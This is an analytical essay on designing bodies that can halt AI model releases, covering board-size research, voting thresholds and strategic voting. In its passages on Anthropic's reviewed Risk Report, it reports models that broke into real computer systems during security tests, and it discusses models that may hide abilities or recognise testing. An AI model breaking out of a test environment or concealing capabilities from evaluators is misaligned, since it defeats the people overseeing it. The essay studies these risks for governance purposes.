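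Acquisitions are the closest parallel to a decision about releasing an AI model, because the supervisory board typically has to consent to them. The researchers studied 147 acquisitions by companies near the line. Over the five trading days around the announcement, share prices of buyers just above the line did 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points worse, relative to the market, than those of buyers just below it. Companies above the line did not make significantly fewer acquisitions, so their larger boards did not appear to restrain them more. The share price changes reflect what investors expected from the deals, and investors can be wrong.

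The evidence on dismissals is less favorable to small boards. Yermack and Wu had found that small US boards were more likely to remove a chief executive after poor results. Jenter and colleagues found no sign that chief executives at companies with larger boards left less often, or that their jobs depended less on performance. But their main sample for this question contains fewer than 30 changes of chief executive, some of which were probably ordinary retirements, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

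The extra directors may also have been weaker than the existing ones. Directors who joined after a company crossed the threshold were more likely to hold at least three directorships and less likely to have executive experience or a doctorate, but none of these differences was statistically significant. If this explanation is right, it matters for AI oversight, where few people are qualified. An overcommitted ninth member may add little to a committee even if nine people can discuss a release well.

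Employee representatives held half the seats at every company near the 10,000-employee line, which makes the comparison cleaner. Jenter and colleagues avoided the 2,000-employee line because employees' share of the seats rises there from a third to a half.

It also makes the findings harder to apply elsewhere. Sadowski describes how shareholder and employee representatives usually meet separately before a board meeting to agree on their positions, and the vice chair may be the only person who then speaks for the employees. Adding members to such a board may create more work in the preparatory meetings without bringing more views to the main one. Employee seats do not seem harmful in themselves, since six studies that Sadowski reviewed found mostly neutral or positive effects, even for shareholders. But no one has shown that four more members would do the same damage on a board without these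 two camps.

The German evidence therefore supports only the claim that a large company with 12 supervisory directors is probably worse off if the law requires it to have 16. It cannot show whether 12 is too many, because none of these companies could legally have fewer.

### Chief executives' children in Denmark

The best evidence on smaller boards comes from Denmark. In *The causal effect of board size*, Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen (2008) studied almost 7,000 small and medium-sized unlisted companies. No law forced these companies to enlarge their boards, so the researchers used the chief executive's number of children as a nearly random source of differences in board size.

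Their 2006 draft sets out the reasoning in detail. Most small Danish companies are family businesses, and chief executives and their relatives held more than half of the board seats in the sample. A chief executive with several adult children has more relatives to appoint. Boards averaged 3.6 members when the chief executive had no adult children and 4.3 when the chief executive had at least four. The link was stronger at companies with relatives on the board, as expected if family appointments explain it.

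This method works only if the number of children affects profits solely through board size. The researchers used company results from 1999 and counted only children aged 18 or over, so profits that year could not have influenced the decision to have them.

Family size could also affect a company's performance in other ways. Families with more children may quarrel more, and the quarrels could hurt the business, which would make larger boards look worse than they are. Raising several children may also leave a chief executive less time to learn how to run a company. As a check, the researchers repeated the test using the number of children the company's founders had, which is even further removed from current management, and reached similar conclusions.

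The researchers first predicted each company's board size from the number of adult children and company characteristics such as assets and age. They then tested whether companies with larger predicted boards had lower profits. Each adult child added only about 0.08 directors, so the method needs thousands of companies to detect an effect on profits.

In an ordinary comparison, each extra director was associated with a return on assets about 0.7 percentage points lower. The estimate based on the chief executive's children was a fall of 1.6 points, with a margin of error running from a fall of more than 4 points to a gain of about 1 point. Because the two estimates did not differ significantly, Bennedsen and colleagues concluded that the ordinary comparison was sound and preferred it as the more precise. This is weak support for it, because an estimate with such a wide margin will seldom differ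 significantly from any plausible figure.

The Danish study is more useful for ruling out very large effects. In Finland, Eisenberg and colleagues had tried to separate cause from effect and estimated that going from three directors to four cut return on assets by about 11 percentage points. Adams and Mehran questioned their method's assumption that belonging to a corporate group has no direct effect on profits. Bennedsen and colleagues also got 11 points when they applied the method to their Danish companies. But they found that among companies with boards of the same size, those in groups had returns about 3 points lower, so the Finnish method had counted a disadvantage of belonging to a group as an effect of board size.

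### Where the harm begins in small boards

The Danish averages hardly change between three and five directors and then drop.

| Directors | Companies | Average assets (million kroner) | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,191 | 10.6 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 1,459 | 18.5 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 794 | 26.3 | 6.6% |
| 6 | 251 | 95.0 | 5.2% |
| 7 or more | 155 | 171.3 | 3.6% |

After adjusting for company size, industry, ownership and other factors, Bennedsen and colleagues found no significant difference among boards of three, four and five. Return on assets was 1.9 percentage points lower at companies with six directors than at those with smaller boards, and 3.3 points lower at companies with seven or more. In the published paper, they therefore conclude that the harm starts at six members.

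That cutoff is less certain than it looks because it comes from the ordinary comparison, not the test using children. Companies in that comparison chose their own board size, and those with six directors had about nine times the assets of those with three. The researchers adjusted for size, but a company that outgrows its family board may also differ in ways its accounts don't show. In an earlier version of the research, *Board Size Effects in Closely Held Corporations*, Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen (2004) used the test with founders' children on a somewhat different sample, and found harm only at seven or more directors.

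The evidence for boards of three to five is stronger, because there are over 6,000 companies in that range and their results are very similar. Expanding a committee from three members to five is unlikely to do much harm through size alone. But the extra director in the Danish test is often the chief executive's son or daughter, who may bring neither expertise nor independence. We can therefore learn little from the test about what a company gains from a fifth director who has both.

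The German result fits poorly with Yermack's US data, where company value hardly fell beyond ten directors. Neither the German nor the Danish study can settle what happens between six directors and twelve, so they give almost no help in choosing between seven, nine and eleven seats. The Danish researchers put every board of seven or more into one group of 155 companies, and German law requires boards of at least 12 at companies of the size that Jenter and colleagues studied.

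## Where findings about companies do not carry over

A body that can halt a model release has no profits to measure, so studies of company boards apply to it only if the problems that make large boards worse would also affect its members. There are good reasons to think they would. Free-riding and slow discussion can affect any group, and the Danish and German companies that did worse with larger boards had little else in common.

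Free-riding could do even more damage on a halting body than on a company board, because its members have so much to read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A member who hasn't read the chapter on misalignment will find that harder to hide on a body of five than on a body of fifteen, where each member can assume that someone else has checked it.

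Bodies that can halt a model release differ from company boards in what counts as failure, how many members they have, what they decide, whom they answer to and who prepares their evidence. Without these differences, the advice to keep boards small would apply to them almost unchanged.

### Average profit and rare disasters

Return on assets and Tobin's Q reflect a company's overall performance. A body that can halt a model release exists to prevent rare disasters, and a board that is good at improving overall performance can be bad at preventing them.

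Suppose a company with a small board earns 8% on its assets in a normal year, but has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a disaster that costs it half its assets. Its average return is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 50, or about 7.4%. A company with a large board earns 7% in a normal year and has a 1-in-500 chance of the same disaster, for an average return of 0.998 × 7 − 0.002 × 50, or about 6.9%. The small board would look better in a study of average profits, even though its company has disasters five times as often. These averages also leave out any harm to people outside the company.

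Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, found that companies with larger boards had steadier share returns, return on assets and Tobin's Q. They also spent less on research and development and made fewer acquisitions. Cheng argues that larger boards make less extreme decisions because they need more compromises to reach agreement.

Executives' pay may also explain part of the link between smaller boards and risk-taking. *Board size and firm risk-taking* (Wang, 2012) examined managers' incentives alongside investment policy. *Corporate governance and risk-taking of Chinese firms* (Huang and Wang, 2015) found that Chinese companies with smaller boards had more variable results, made riskier investments and tied executives' pay more closely to performance. A chief executive who earns more when results are good has a reason to take risks, whatever the size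 of the board.

Banks are the closest parallel to AI developers in this research because a bank's failure can impose great costs on society, as Gontarek and Belghitar note. In *Strong boards, CEO power and bank risk-taking*, Pathan (2009) studied 212 large US bank holding companies from 1997 to 2004 and found that those with small boards took more risk. Chen, Peng and Wang (2010) found the same pattern among insurers.

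Other studies of banks have produced different results. Loh and Chan (2017), in *Bank risk taking behaviour in Malaysia*, found that listed Malaysian banks with larger boards took more risk between 2001 and 2012. *The effect of CEO power on bank risk* (2020) reports that US banks with powerful chief executives and relatively weak balance sheets were more likely to take risks, and finds little evidence that the size of the executive board restrained them.

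Most of these studies measure ordinary variation in company results, which can be steady for years before a disaster. The 2008 financial crisis is a harder test because many banks failed or nearly failed. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. One reason was that these boards raised more capital by selling new shares, which made the companies safer but moved wealth from existing shareholders to lenders. Measured by share price, this caution would have looked like poor performance.

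Ellul and Yerramilli examined 74 large US bank holding companies and scored the strength and independence of each one's risk management. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Neither study was about board size. According to the British review of bank governance that Adams and Mehran criticized, listed British banks had larger boards than other listed companies in 2007 and 2008. Large boards did not keep those banks out of trouble, but banks have larger boards in most periods, so the comparison cannot show whether smaller boards would have done better.

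Banks' risk committees, which resemble a body that can halt a model release more than full boards do, may have been too inactive for their size to matter. A survey of 20 large banks found that most had a risk committee in 2007, but that most of these committees met very infrequently and had too few independent members with financial knowledge.

Even if larger boards are more cautious, shareholders may not want caution. *Board Size, Firm Risk, and Equity Discount* starts from the fact that risk affects shareholders and lenders in opposite ways. Shareholders collect the gains from a successful gamble and can lose no more than they invested, while lenders get back at most what they are owed and can lose a lot if the gamble fails. A larger, more cautious board could therefore help a company borrow cheaply while lowering its share value. The public's position is more like the lenders', since it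 bears most of the harm from releasing an unsafe model and receives only part of the benefit from a successful release.

Caution would help a halting body only if it made members more willing to halt a release, and Cheng's explanation does not guarantee that. If a release goes ahead unless the body stops it, members may see a halt as the extreme choice, especially after the company has announced a launch date. A large group looking for a compromise might then settle for a one-week delay or an extra warning to users. But if the release needs the body's approval, members who cannot agree will at least delay it.

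There is also little evidence that larger boards make companies more cautious. Companies with stable businesses may instead choose larger boards. In Germany, where the law set board size, companies with larger boards did not make significantly fewer acquisitions. Concern about disasters weakens the advice to keep boards small, because caution can lower the average profits that studies measure. It doesn't reverse the advice, since nobody has shown that adding members prevents disasters.

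### The sizes that researchers compared

The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have about five to seven members, while the German evidence comes from comparing boards of about 12 with boards of about 16. Applying that evidence to these bodies means assuming that adding two people does similar damage to a group less than half that size.

There is reason to doubt this, because members of a body of seven still have more time each to speak than members of the board of eight that Lipton and Lorsch thought small enough for a frank discussion.

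The number of working relationships also grows faster than the group itself. A group of n people contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, and each pair needs some mutual trust if members are to criticize one another openly.

| Members | Pairs | Minutes each in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 66 | 5 |
| 16 | 120 | 3.8 |

Going from five members to seven adds 11 pairs of members, while going from 12 to 16 adds 54. If coordination problems grow with the number of pairs, we can infer little about the smaller change from the German result. If they grow with the percentage increase in members, the smaller change could be just as harmful, because it is a 40% increase and going from 12 to 16 is a 33% increase. The company studies do not show which is right.

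The Danish study covers boards of this size, but its evidence of harm at six or more members comes from companies, mostly small family businesses, that had chosen their own board size.

A single departure can disrupt a very small body in a way that studies of large boards can't detect. A board of 16 loses about 6% of its members when one leaves, while a body of five loses 20%. One vacancy on Anthropic's board was enough to end the majority held by the Trust's directors.

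The advice to keep boards small is much weaker at the sizes relevant here. The German evidence is a good reason not to create a 16-member body to halt releases, but it gives no reason to cut one from seven members to five.

### Advice, dismissals and yes-or-no votes

Directors supervise the company and advise its chief executive. Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The determinants of board structure*, studied nearly 7,000 companies from 1990 to 2004 and found that board structure was consistent with the costs and benefits of both jobs. Coles and his co-authors see advice as the benefit of larger boards.

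The main benefit that researchers attribute to large boards, more advice and contacts, is smaller for a body that can halt a model release. A chief executive can act on useful advice from a banker, an engineer and a former regulator together. A halting body has to combine its members' opinions into one answer, usually yes or no. It can attach conditions, but it does not need a director who has contacts in a new market.

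Having many members is a greater disadvantage when a decision is urgent. A company can usually plan an acquisition around its board's few meetings a year, but an AI developer may want an answer about a release within days. Finding a time when eleven busy outsiders can meet is harder than finding one for five, and a scheduling delay has the same effect on users as a short false halt.

The argument for more members is that the body needs to understand several very different dangers. Someone who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may know little about breaking into computer networks or detecting deception in an AI system. A body of three would probably lack at least one of these skills. But a body can take advice from people without giving them a vote, as the European Commission does with the EU's scientific panel.

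Dismissing a chief executive is probably the closest that ordinary directors come to voting for a halt, and small boards showed an advantage there in US data but not in German data. On balance, the nature of a halt decision strengthens the advice to keep boards small, as long as members can consult specialists who do not vote.

### Whom the members answer to

Shareholders elect a company's directors and can replace them. Much of the research assumes that a good board serves shareholders well, so Tobin's Q seems a sensible measure of success. Pathan makes this assumption explicit by defining a strong bank board as one that reflects shareholders' interests, and counts small boards as strong. On this account, small boards took more risk because they were acting in shareholders' interests.

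Copying the small-board advice is risky if the members of a halting body answer to the company's owners. Making such a body more effective could lead it to release more models that it should have halted, because its members would be better at finding ways to launch a profitable model. Similarly, Erkens, Hung and Matos found that companies with more institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, took more risk before the financial crisis, and their shareholders lost more when it came.

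Anthropic's trustees, who hold no equity, and the chair of OpenAI's committee have weaker ties to shareholders than a typical company director does. This gives them less reason to favor a launch, but also less reason to do the work well. A director who owns shares loses money when a bad decision hurts the company, whereas a trustee without shares mainly risks their reputation. Members are even more likely to leave the difficult reading to others if nobody outside the body can remove them. A small body reduces this temptation because each member's contribution is more visible.

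Reputation only works as an incentive if outsiders can find out who voted for what. If a body of five allows the release of a model that later does serious harm, the public could hold each member responsible more easily than on a body of fifteen. But none of these bodies publishes its votes, so having fewer members cannot make each one more accountable to the public.

The chief executive may also win over the members. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, found that share returns varied more at companies whose chief executives had more power over the board and other top managers. This suggests that a body that stops resisting the chief executive can expose a company to more extreme results. A small body is easier to win over, because a majority takes only three people on a body of five, compared with five on a body of nine.

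The advice to keep boards small is reversed for a committee that answers to shareholders, because greater efficiency may make it easier for the committee to approve releases. The advice is stronger when members have no stake in the company, because they have even less reason to do their share of the work.

### Evidence that the company prepares

Ordinary directors also depend on management for information. Gontarek and Belghitar write that an unrestrained chief executive at a bank restricts the board's access to information about risk. But directors can check what executives tell them against audited accounts, the company's share price and the terms lenders offer it. A body deciding whether to halt a model release has few such checks, because almost everything it knows about the model comes from tests that the company designed, ran and described.

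On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review that illustrates how hard this evidence is to judge. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

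Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that its tests were unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if they had. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that each claim might be weaker than it looked. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed, or recognize more often than it realized that they were being tested.

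Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will become less reassuring as models improve. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

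Two members of a halting body could read that review and reasonably vote in opposite ways. A member who asks whether the model is safe would probably allow the release, since the reviewers agreed that the risk was low. A member who asks whether the company has shown that the model is safe would probably vote to halt, since the reviewers found the evidence inadequate. A body that hasn't settled which question it is answering may split for reasons unrelated to the model, and changing the number of members will not help.

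A similar case had arisen in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

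The reviewers described the October review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. This greater access did not settle whether the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

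METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A member of a body that can halt a release could therefore have every document and still not know how to vote.

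The company may not know all the relevant facts itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some records. Staff found these records, and with them a fourth incident, while preparing material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A halting body that met in early August would have known of only three incidents, however carefully it deliberated.

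The Next Web reports a longer gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping someone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report. Anyone who assumed during those eleven months that the filters covered all use of the models would have been wrong.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the problem is more basic than missing facts. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

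A halting body could commission that kind of investigation. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report but has not done so. Time would be an obstacle, since METR's two reviews of Anthropic's report came out nearly ten and twelve weeks after its publication on August 14. A body with a few days to decide would need investigators already at work inside the company.

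A halting body's dependence on evidence from the company strengthens the case for a small board, because adding members does little to reduce that dependence. Nine people who read the same incomplete report have no more facts than five, and they can all make the same mistake, so the extra votes protect less against error than they otherwise would. A halting body with money for four more part-time members would probably do better to spend it on full-time investigators.

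## How the number of members and the votes required change the chance of error

Researchers who study company boards count directors, not the votes a decision requires, so their findings help little in choosing a halt threshold. Probability is more useful because, if we know each member's chance of judging a release correctly, we can calculate how often a body of any size will make each kind of error. Nobody has measured how well people judge AI model releases, so we have to assume those chances. The way the results change with size and threshold is therefore more informative than any single figure.

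### Five members who vote independently

Suppose each of five members votes to halt a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that they vote independently, so that once we know whether the model is dangerous, knowing one member's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

If a halt requires two votes, a dangerous model gets out when no member votes to halt it or only one does. The chance that nobody votes to halt is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. The chance that one particular member votes to halt and the other four do not is 0.7 × 0.3^4, or about 0.57%. Any of the five could be that member, so the chance of exactly one halt vote is about 2.8%. The body therefore releases about 3.1% of dangerous models and stops about 96.9%.

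The general formula adds up the chances of every result that reaches the threshold:

Chance of a halt = sum, for k from t to n, of [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of members, t is the halt threshold and p is each member's chance of voting to halt. The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which k members vote to halt. With p at 0.7 and then at 0.2, the formula gives these results for five members:

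| Votes needed to halt | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring more votes to halt a release reduces false halts but increases false releases, by amounts that differ at each step. Requiring two votes instead of one avoids halting about 41 of every 100 safe models but releases about three more of every 100 dangerous ones. Requiring three votes instead of two avoids halting another 20 safe models but releases 13 more dangerous ones. A body that halts only by unanimous vote releases five out of six dangerous models.

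Adding members can reduce either false halts or false releases, depending on how many votes a halt requires. A nine-member board that needs three votes to halt a release stops 99.6% of dangerous models and 26.2% of safe ones. Compared with a five-member board that needs two votes, it has about the same rate of false halts and about a seventh of the false releases. If the nine-member board needs four votes, it stops 97.5% of dangerous models and 8.6% of safe ones, so nearly all the benefit of the extra members is in avoiding false halts.

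### Condorcet's theorem

The best-known result about group size, from the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, is that if members vote independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each member has a 0.7 probability of spotting a dangerous model, one member alone catches 70% of them, while a majority vote catches 83.7% with five members, 90.1% with nine and 95% with fifteen.

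The theorem also implies that a larger group does worse if each member is wrong more than half the time. Suppose a model has an unusual danger that each member has only a 0.4 chance of noticing. A five-member board voting by majority would stop the release 31.7% of the time, and a nine-member board only 26.7%. This could easily happen on a board whose members each understand only some of the dangers.

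Requiring fewer votes to halt a release protects against this better than adding members does. A five-member body that needs only two votes would stop the same model 66.3% of the time. It would still halt about a quarter of safe models, but it would no longer depend on most of its members understanding every kind of danger.

### When members share a mistake

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, because the members of a halting body all rely on the same evidence from the company.

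Suppose that in 30% of cases all the members read the evidence the same way and vote together, so the group is as accurate as one person. In the other 70% they judge independently, as before. Shared misreadings then lead the group to release a dangerous model in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of cases. With five members and a threshold of two, independent errors add 0.7 × 3.1%, for a total of 11.2%. With nine members and a threshold of three, they add 0.7 × 0.4%, for a total of 9.3%.

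Going from five members to nine cuts false releases by 86% without the shared readings, but by only 17% with them. With the shared readings, no number of members could get the rate of false releases below 9% or the rate of false halts below 6%.

Under shared evidence, the main benefit of a larger body is that it halts fewer safe models. If the nine members need four votes, they release 10.8% of dangerous models, about the same share as the five, but halt only 12% of safe ones, compared with 24.4% for the five.

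Better evidence from outside investigators would improve safety more than four extra members would if it raised the chance that the shared reading is right about a dangerous model from 70% to 85%. A five-member board would then release 6.7% of dangerous models.

### The best threshold for given costs

The right number of votes to require depends on how common dangerous models are and on how much worse a false release is than a false halt. Suppose 2% of the models that reach the body are dangerous, so the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 49 before anyone votes.

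Members vote to halt 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so a vote to halt multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. A vote to release multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If two of five members vote to halt and three vote to release, the odds go from 1/49 to 1/49 × 3.5^2 × 0.375^3, or about 1 to 76. Halting models with this split stops about 76 safe models for each dangerous one, which is worthwhile if a false release does more than 76 times as much harm as a false halt.

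The same calculation for every possible vote gives the point at which halting becomes the cheaper choice:

| Votes to halt, out of five | Odds that the model is dangerous | A halt is worthwhile if a false release costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 6,600 | 6,600 times a false halt |
| 1 | 1 to 708 | 708 times |
| 2 | 1 to 76 | 76 times |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 8 times |
| 4 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.9 times |
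| 5 | 10.7 to 1 | 0.1 times |

If a false release and a false halt are equally harmful, the best threshold for a five-member board is four votes to halt. If a false release is 100 times as harmful, the best threshold is two votes, and at 1,000 times it is one. Switching one vote from release to halt multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 3.5 ÷ 0.375, or about nine. So, as a rule of thumb, the threshold should fall by one vote each time the relative harm of a false release goes up tenfold.

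We can also compare the total cost of errors for five and nine members. Counting each false halt as one unit, the average cost over 1,000 releases, with independent votes, is:

| Cost of a false release | Best threshold, five members | Total cost | Best threshold, nine members | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 89 | 5 | 39 |
| 100 | 2 | 319 | 4 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 707 | 3 | 342 |

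In the third row, a five-member board releases an average of 0.6 of the 20 dangerous models, a loss of 62 units, and halts 257 safe ones. A nine-member board reduces the total loss by 58%. If members share a single reading in 30% of cases, the total loss in that row rises to 462 units for five members and 333 for nine, and the reduction falls to 28%.

A body that follows the best rule will look overcautious. With a threshold of two votes, it halts about 277 of every 1,000 models, and only 19 of those are dangerous. Critics could truthfully complain that about 13 of every 14 halts were mistakes, even though changing the threshold would raise the total cost. The company may also prefer a different rule because it bears only part of the harm from a false release. If a false release costs the public 100 times as much as a false halt, but costs the company only ten times as much as a false halt,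 the best threshold is two votes for the public and three for the company.

The 2% share of dangerous models is also a guess. If the share were 10%, two votes would be the best threshold for a halt when a false release is between 14 and 130 times as bad as a false halt. At 2%, that range is 76 to 708 times. Someone who thinks dangerous models are becoming more common should therefore want a halt to require fewer votes, even if their view of how bad each error is stays the same.

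Shared evidence also makes a unanimous vote less reassuring than it looks. Suppose again that members all take the same reading in 30% of cases. If they vote five to none for release, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 250, because they may all have made the same mistake. If they vote four to one, the chance is only about 1 in 700, because the disagreement shows that they judged separately. Real members can share part of a mistake and still disagree, so this example exaggerates the difference, but the direction is plausible. *When consensus acquits* makes a similar case about judges whom somebody may have captured, and cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, which distrusted unanimous verdicts.

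### What Sah and Stiglitz add

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general version of this problem for organizations that accept or reject business projects. They assumed that all members have the same chance of approving a good project and the same lower chance of approving a bad one. The committee accepts a project if enough members approve it.

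A simple majority is the best rule when members are equally likely to make either error and a project picked at random would break even on average. Those two conditions would rarely hold together for an AI release, so there is no particular reason to prefer majority voting for a body that can halt one. But if the two errors are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a majority as members become more accurate. A badly chosen threshold matters more when the body has poor evidence.

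Sah and Stiglitz also showed that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the number of votes should rise by less than the number of members. Going from five members to nine raises the best threshold by two votes at each of the four cost levels. If a body grew from five to nine members and kept its two-vote threshold, it would halt 56% of safe models. A rule that sets size and threshold separately can therefore go badly wrong when one of them changes.

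Evaluation costs limit the size of a committee, which could otherwise grow until it made no mistakes. As members become more expensive, both the committee and the number of required votes should shrink, with the committee shrinking by more. This conclusion suits AI oversight, where qualified members are scarce. But adding members can eliminate mistakes only if their errors are independent, so a committee that relies on one company's tests could not eliminate them however much it spent.

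A company can also arrange its reviewers in sequence, so that a project reaches the second only if the first approves. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. It needs fewer evaluations than a committee of the same size, because the first reviewers reject some projects, but each stage can add delay. They found that hierarchies do better relative to committees when more of the projects are bad.

Suppose that two bodies of five can each halt a release by majority vote, so that a release needs the consent of both. Together they would release 2.7% of dangerous models (0.163 × 0.163) and halt 11.2% of safe ones. That is much better than one body of five with a two-vote threshold, and slightly worse than one body of nine with a four-vote threshold. These figures assume that the two bodies reach their views independently, which is unlikely if they read the same report. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement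 in the one case where both its board and its Trust must approve a Risk Report.

### Votes that members cast strategically

All of these figures assume that members vote according to what they see. Sah and Stiglitz concluded that members would have no reason to do otherwise if each approves good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half the time. But they compared only voting in line with one's information and voting against it, and a member can also ignore that information and always vote the same way.

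*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a mathematical model of juries in which requiring a unanimous verdict can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. In the model, a larger jury may also be more likely to convict an innocent person. People often assume instead that requiring unanimity protects innocent defendants but acquits more guilty ones.

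A vote matters only when it changes the result. If a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote does this only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who realizes this will reason that the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict despite private doubts. If several jurors do this, nobody's vote is good evidence any longer.

Suppose that a five-member body needs all five votes to halt a release, that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a false release does 100 times as much harm as a false halt. The vote of a member who sees nothing wrong with a model matters only if the other four vote to halt. If those four are voting honestly, the odds in that case are 1.1 to 1 that the model is dangerous. Because a false release is so much more harmful, the member should still vote to halt.

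The other members can reason in the same way, so honest voting is not stable. Voting becomes stable when members who see a danger always vote to halt and members who see no danger vote to halt about 88% of the time, the rate at which they gain nothing by changing their vote. The body then stops 82.7% of dangerous models and 59.2% of safe ones. A two-vote threshold with honest voting does better on both counts, stopping 96.9% of dangerous models and 26.3% of safe ones.

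A rule that lets any one member halt a release has the opposite weakness. A worried member's vote matters only if the other four vote to release the model, and their confidence is a reason to doubt the worry. At the same costs, in the stable voting pattern, worried members vote to halt only about two thirds of the time. The body then releases 4.2% of dangerous models and halts 51.4% of safe ones, and both rates are again worse than under a two-vote threshold. If members hesitate to use it, a single-member veto therefore protects the public less than it seems to.

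With a threshold of two votes, each member does best at these costs by voting honestly, because the threshold already takes the costs into account. But this also requires members to agree on the costs. A member who thinks a false release is only ten times as bad as a false halt would have a reason to vote for release under the same threshold, even after seeing a danger.

### Whether people vote this way

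Members of a real committee may not make these calculations. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They put people in groups of three or six, gave each member a private clue about which of two situations the group was in, and required either a majority or a unanimous vote for the equivalent of a conviction. Some groups could talk before voting.

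Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own clue pointed to innocence, which Guarnaschelli and colleagues found roughly consistent with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions. The participants played a simple game with known probabilities, so the reasoning was easier than it would be for trustees judging a new AI system. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can see when their vote matters and will sometimes vote against their own information because of it.

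Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members wanted the same outcome and in groups whose members had conflicting interests. When members could not talk, the voting rules produced significantly different results, as theory predicted. When they could talk, the differences shrank significantly, and the groups made better decisions under every rule.

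This is the strongest evidence that designers can worry too much about the exact threshold. If a member who has seen a problem explains it to the others, the group can act on it whether it needs two votes or four. The finding applies to a halting body only to the extent that its members talk openly and have time to do so. Members who are short of time may stop talking once they have enough votes, and the threshold would matter again. Discussion also makes votes less independent, which is harmful when a confident colleague persuades everyone to make the same mistake, but not when members pool different facts.

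Goeree and Yariv gave participants private information to exchange. If the members of a body that can halt a release all rely on the same company report, discussion can correct a misreading but can't supply a fact the company left out.

### Effort and the size of the group

The voting arithmetic treats members' accuracy as fixed, but free-riding can lower it. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models free-riding among identical members who spend resources to gather information and then vote.

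He concluded that a good voting rule has to give members a reason to learn as well as combine what they know. A rule requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if the information available to each member is accurate enough, however hard that information is to get. For a halting body whose default is release, this is a reason to avoid a high halt threshold, since the evidence about dangerous models is often poor.

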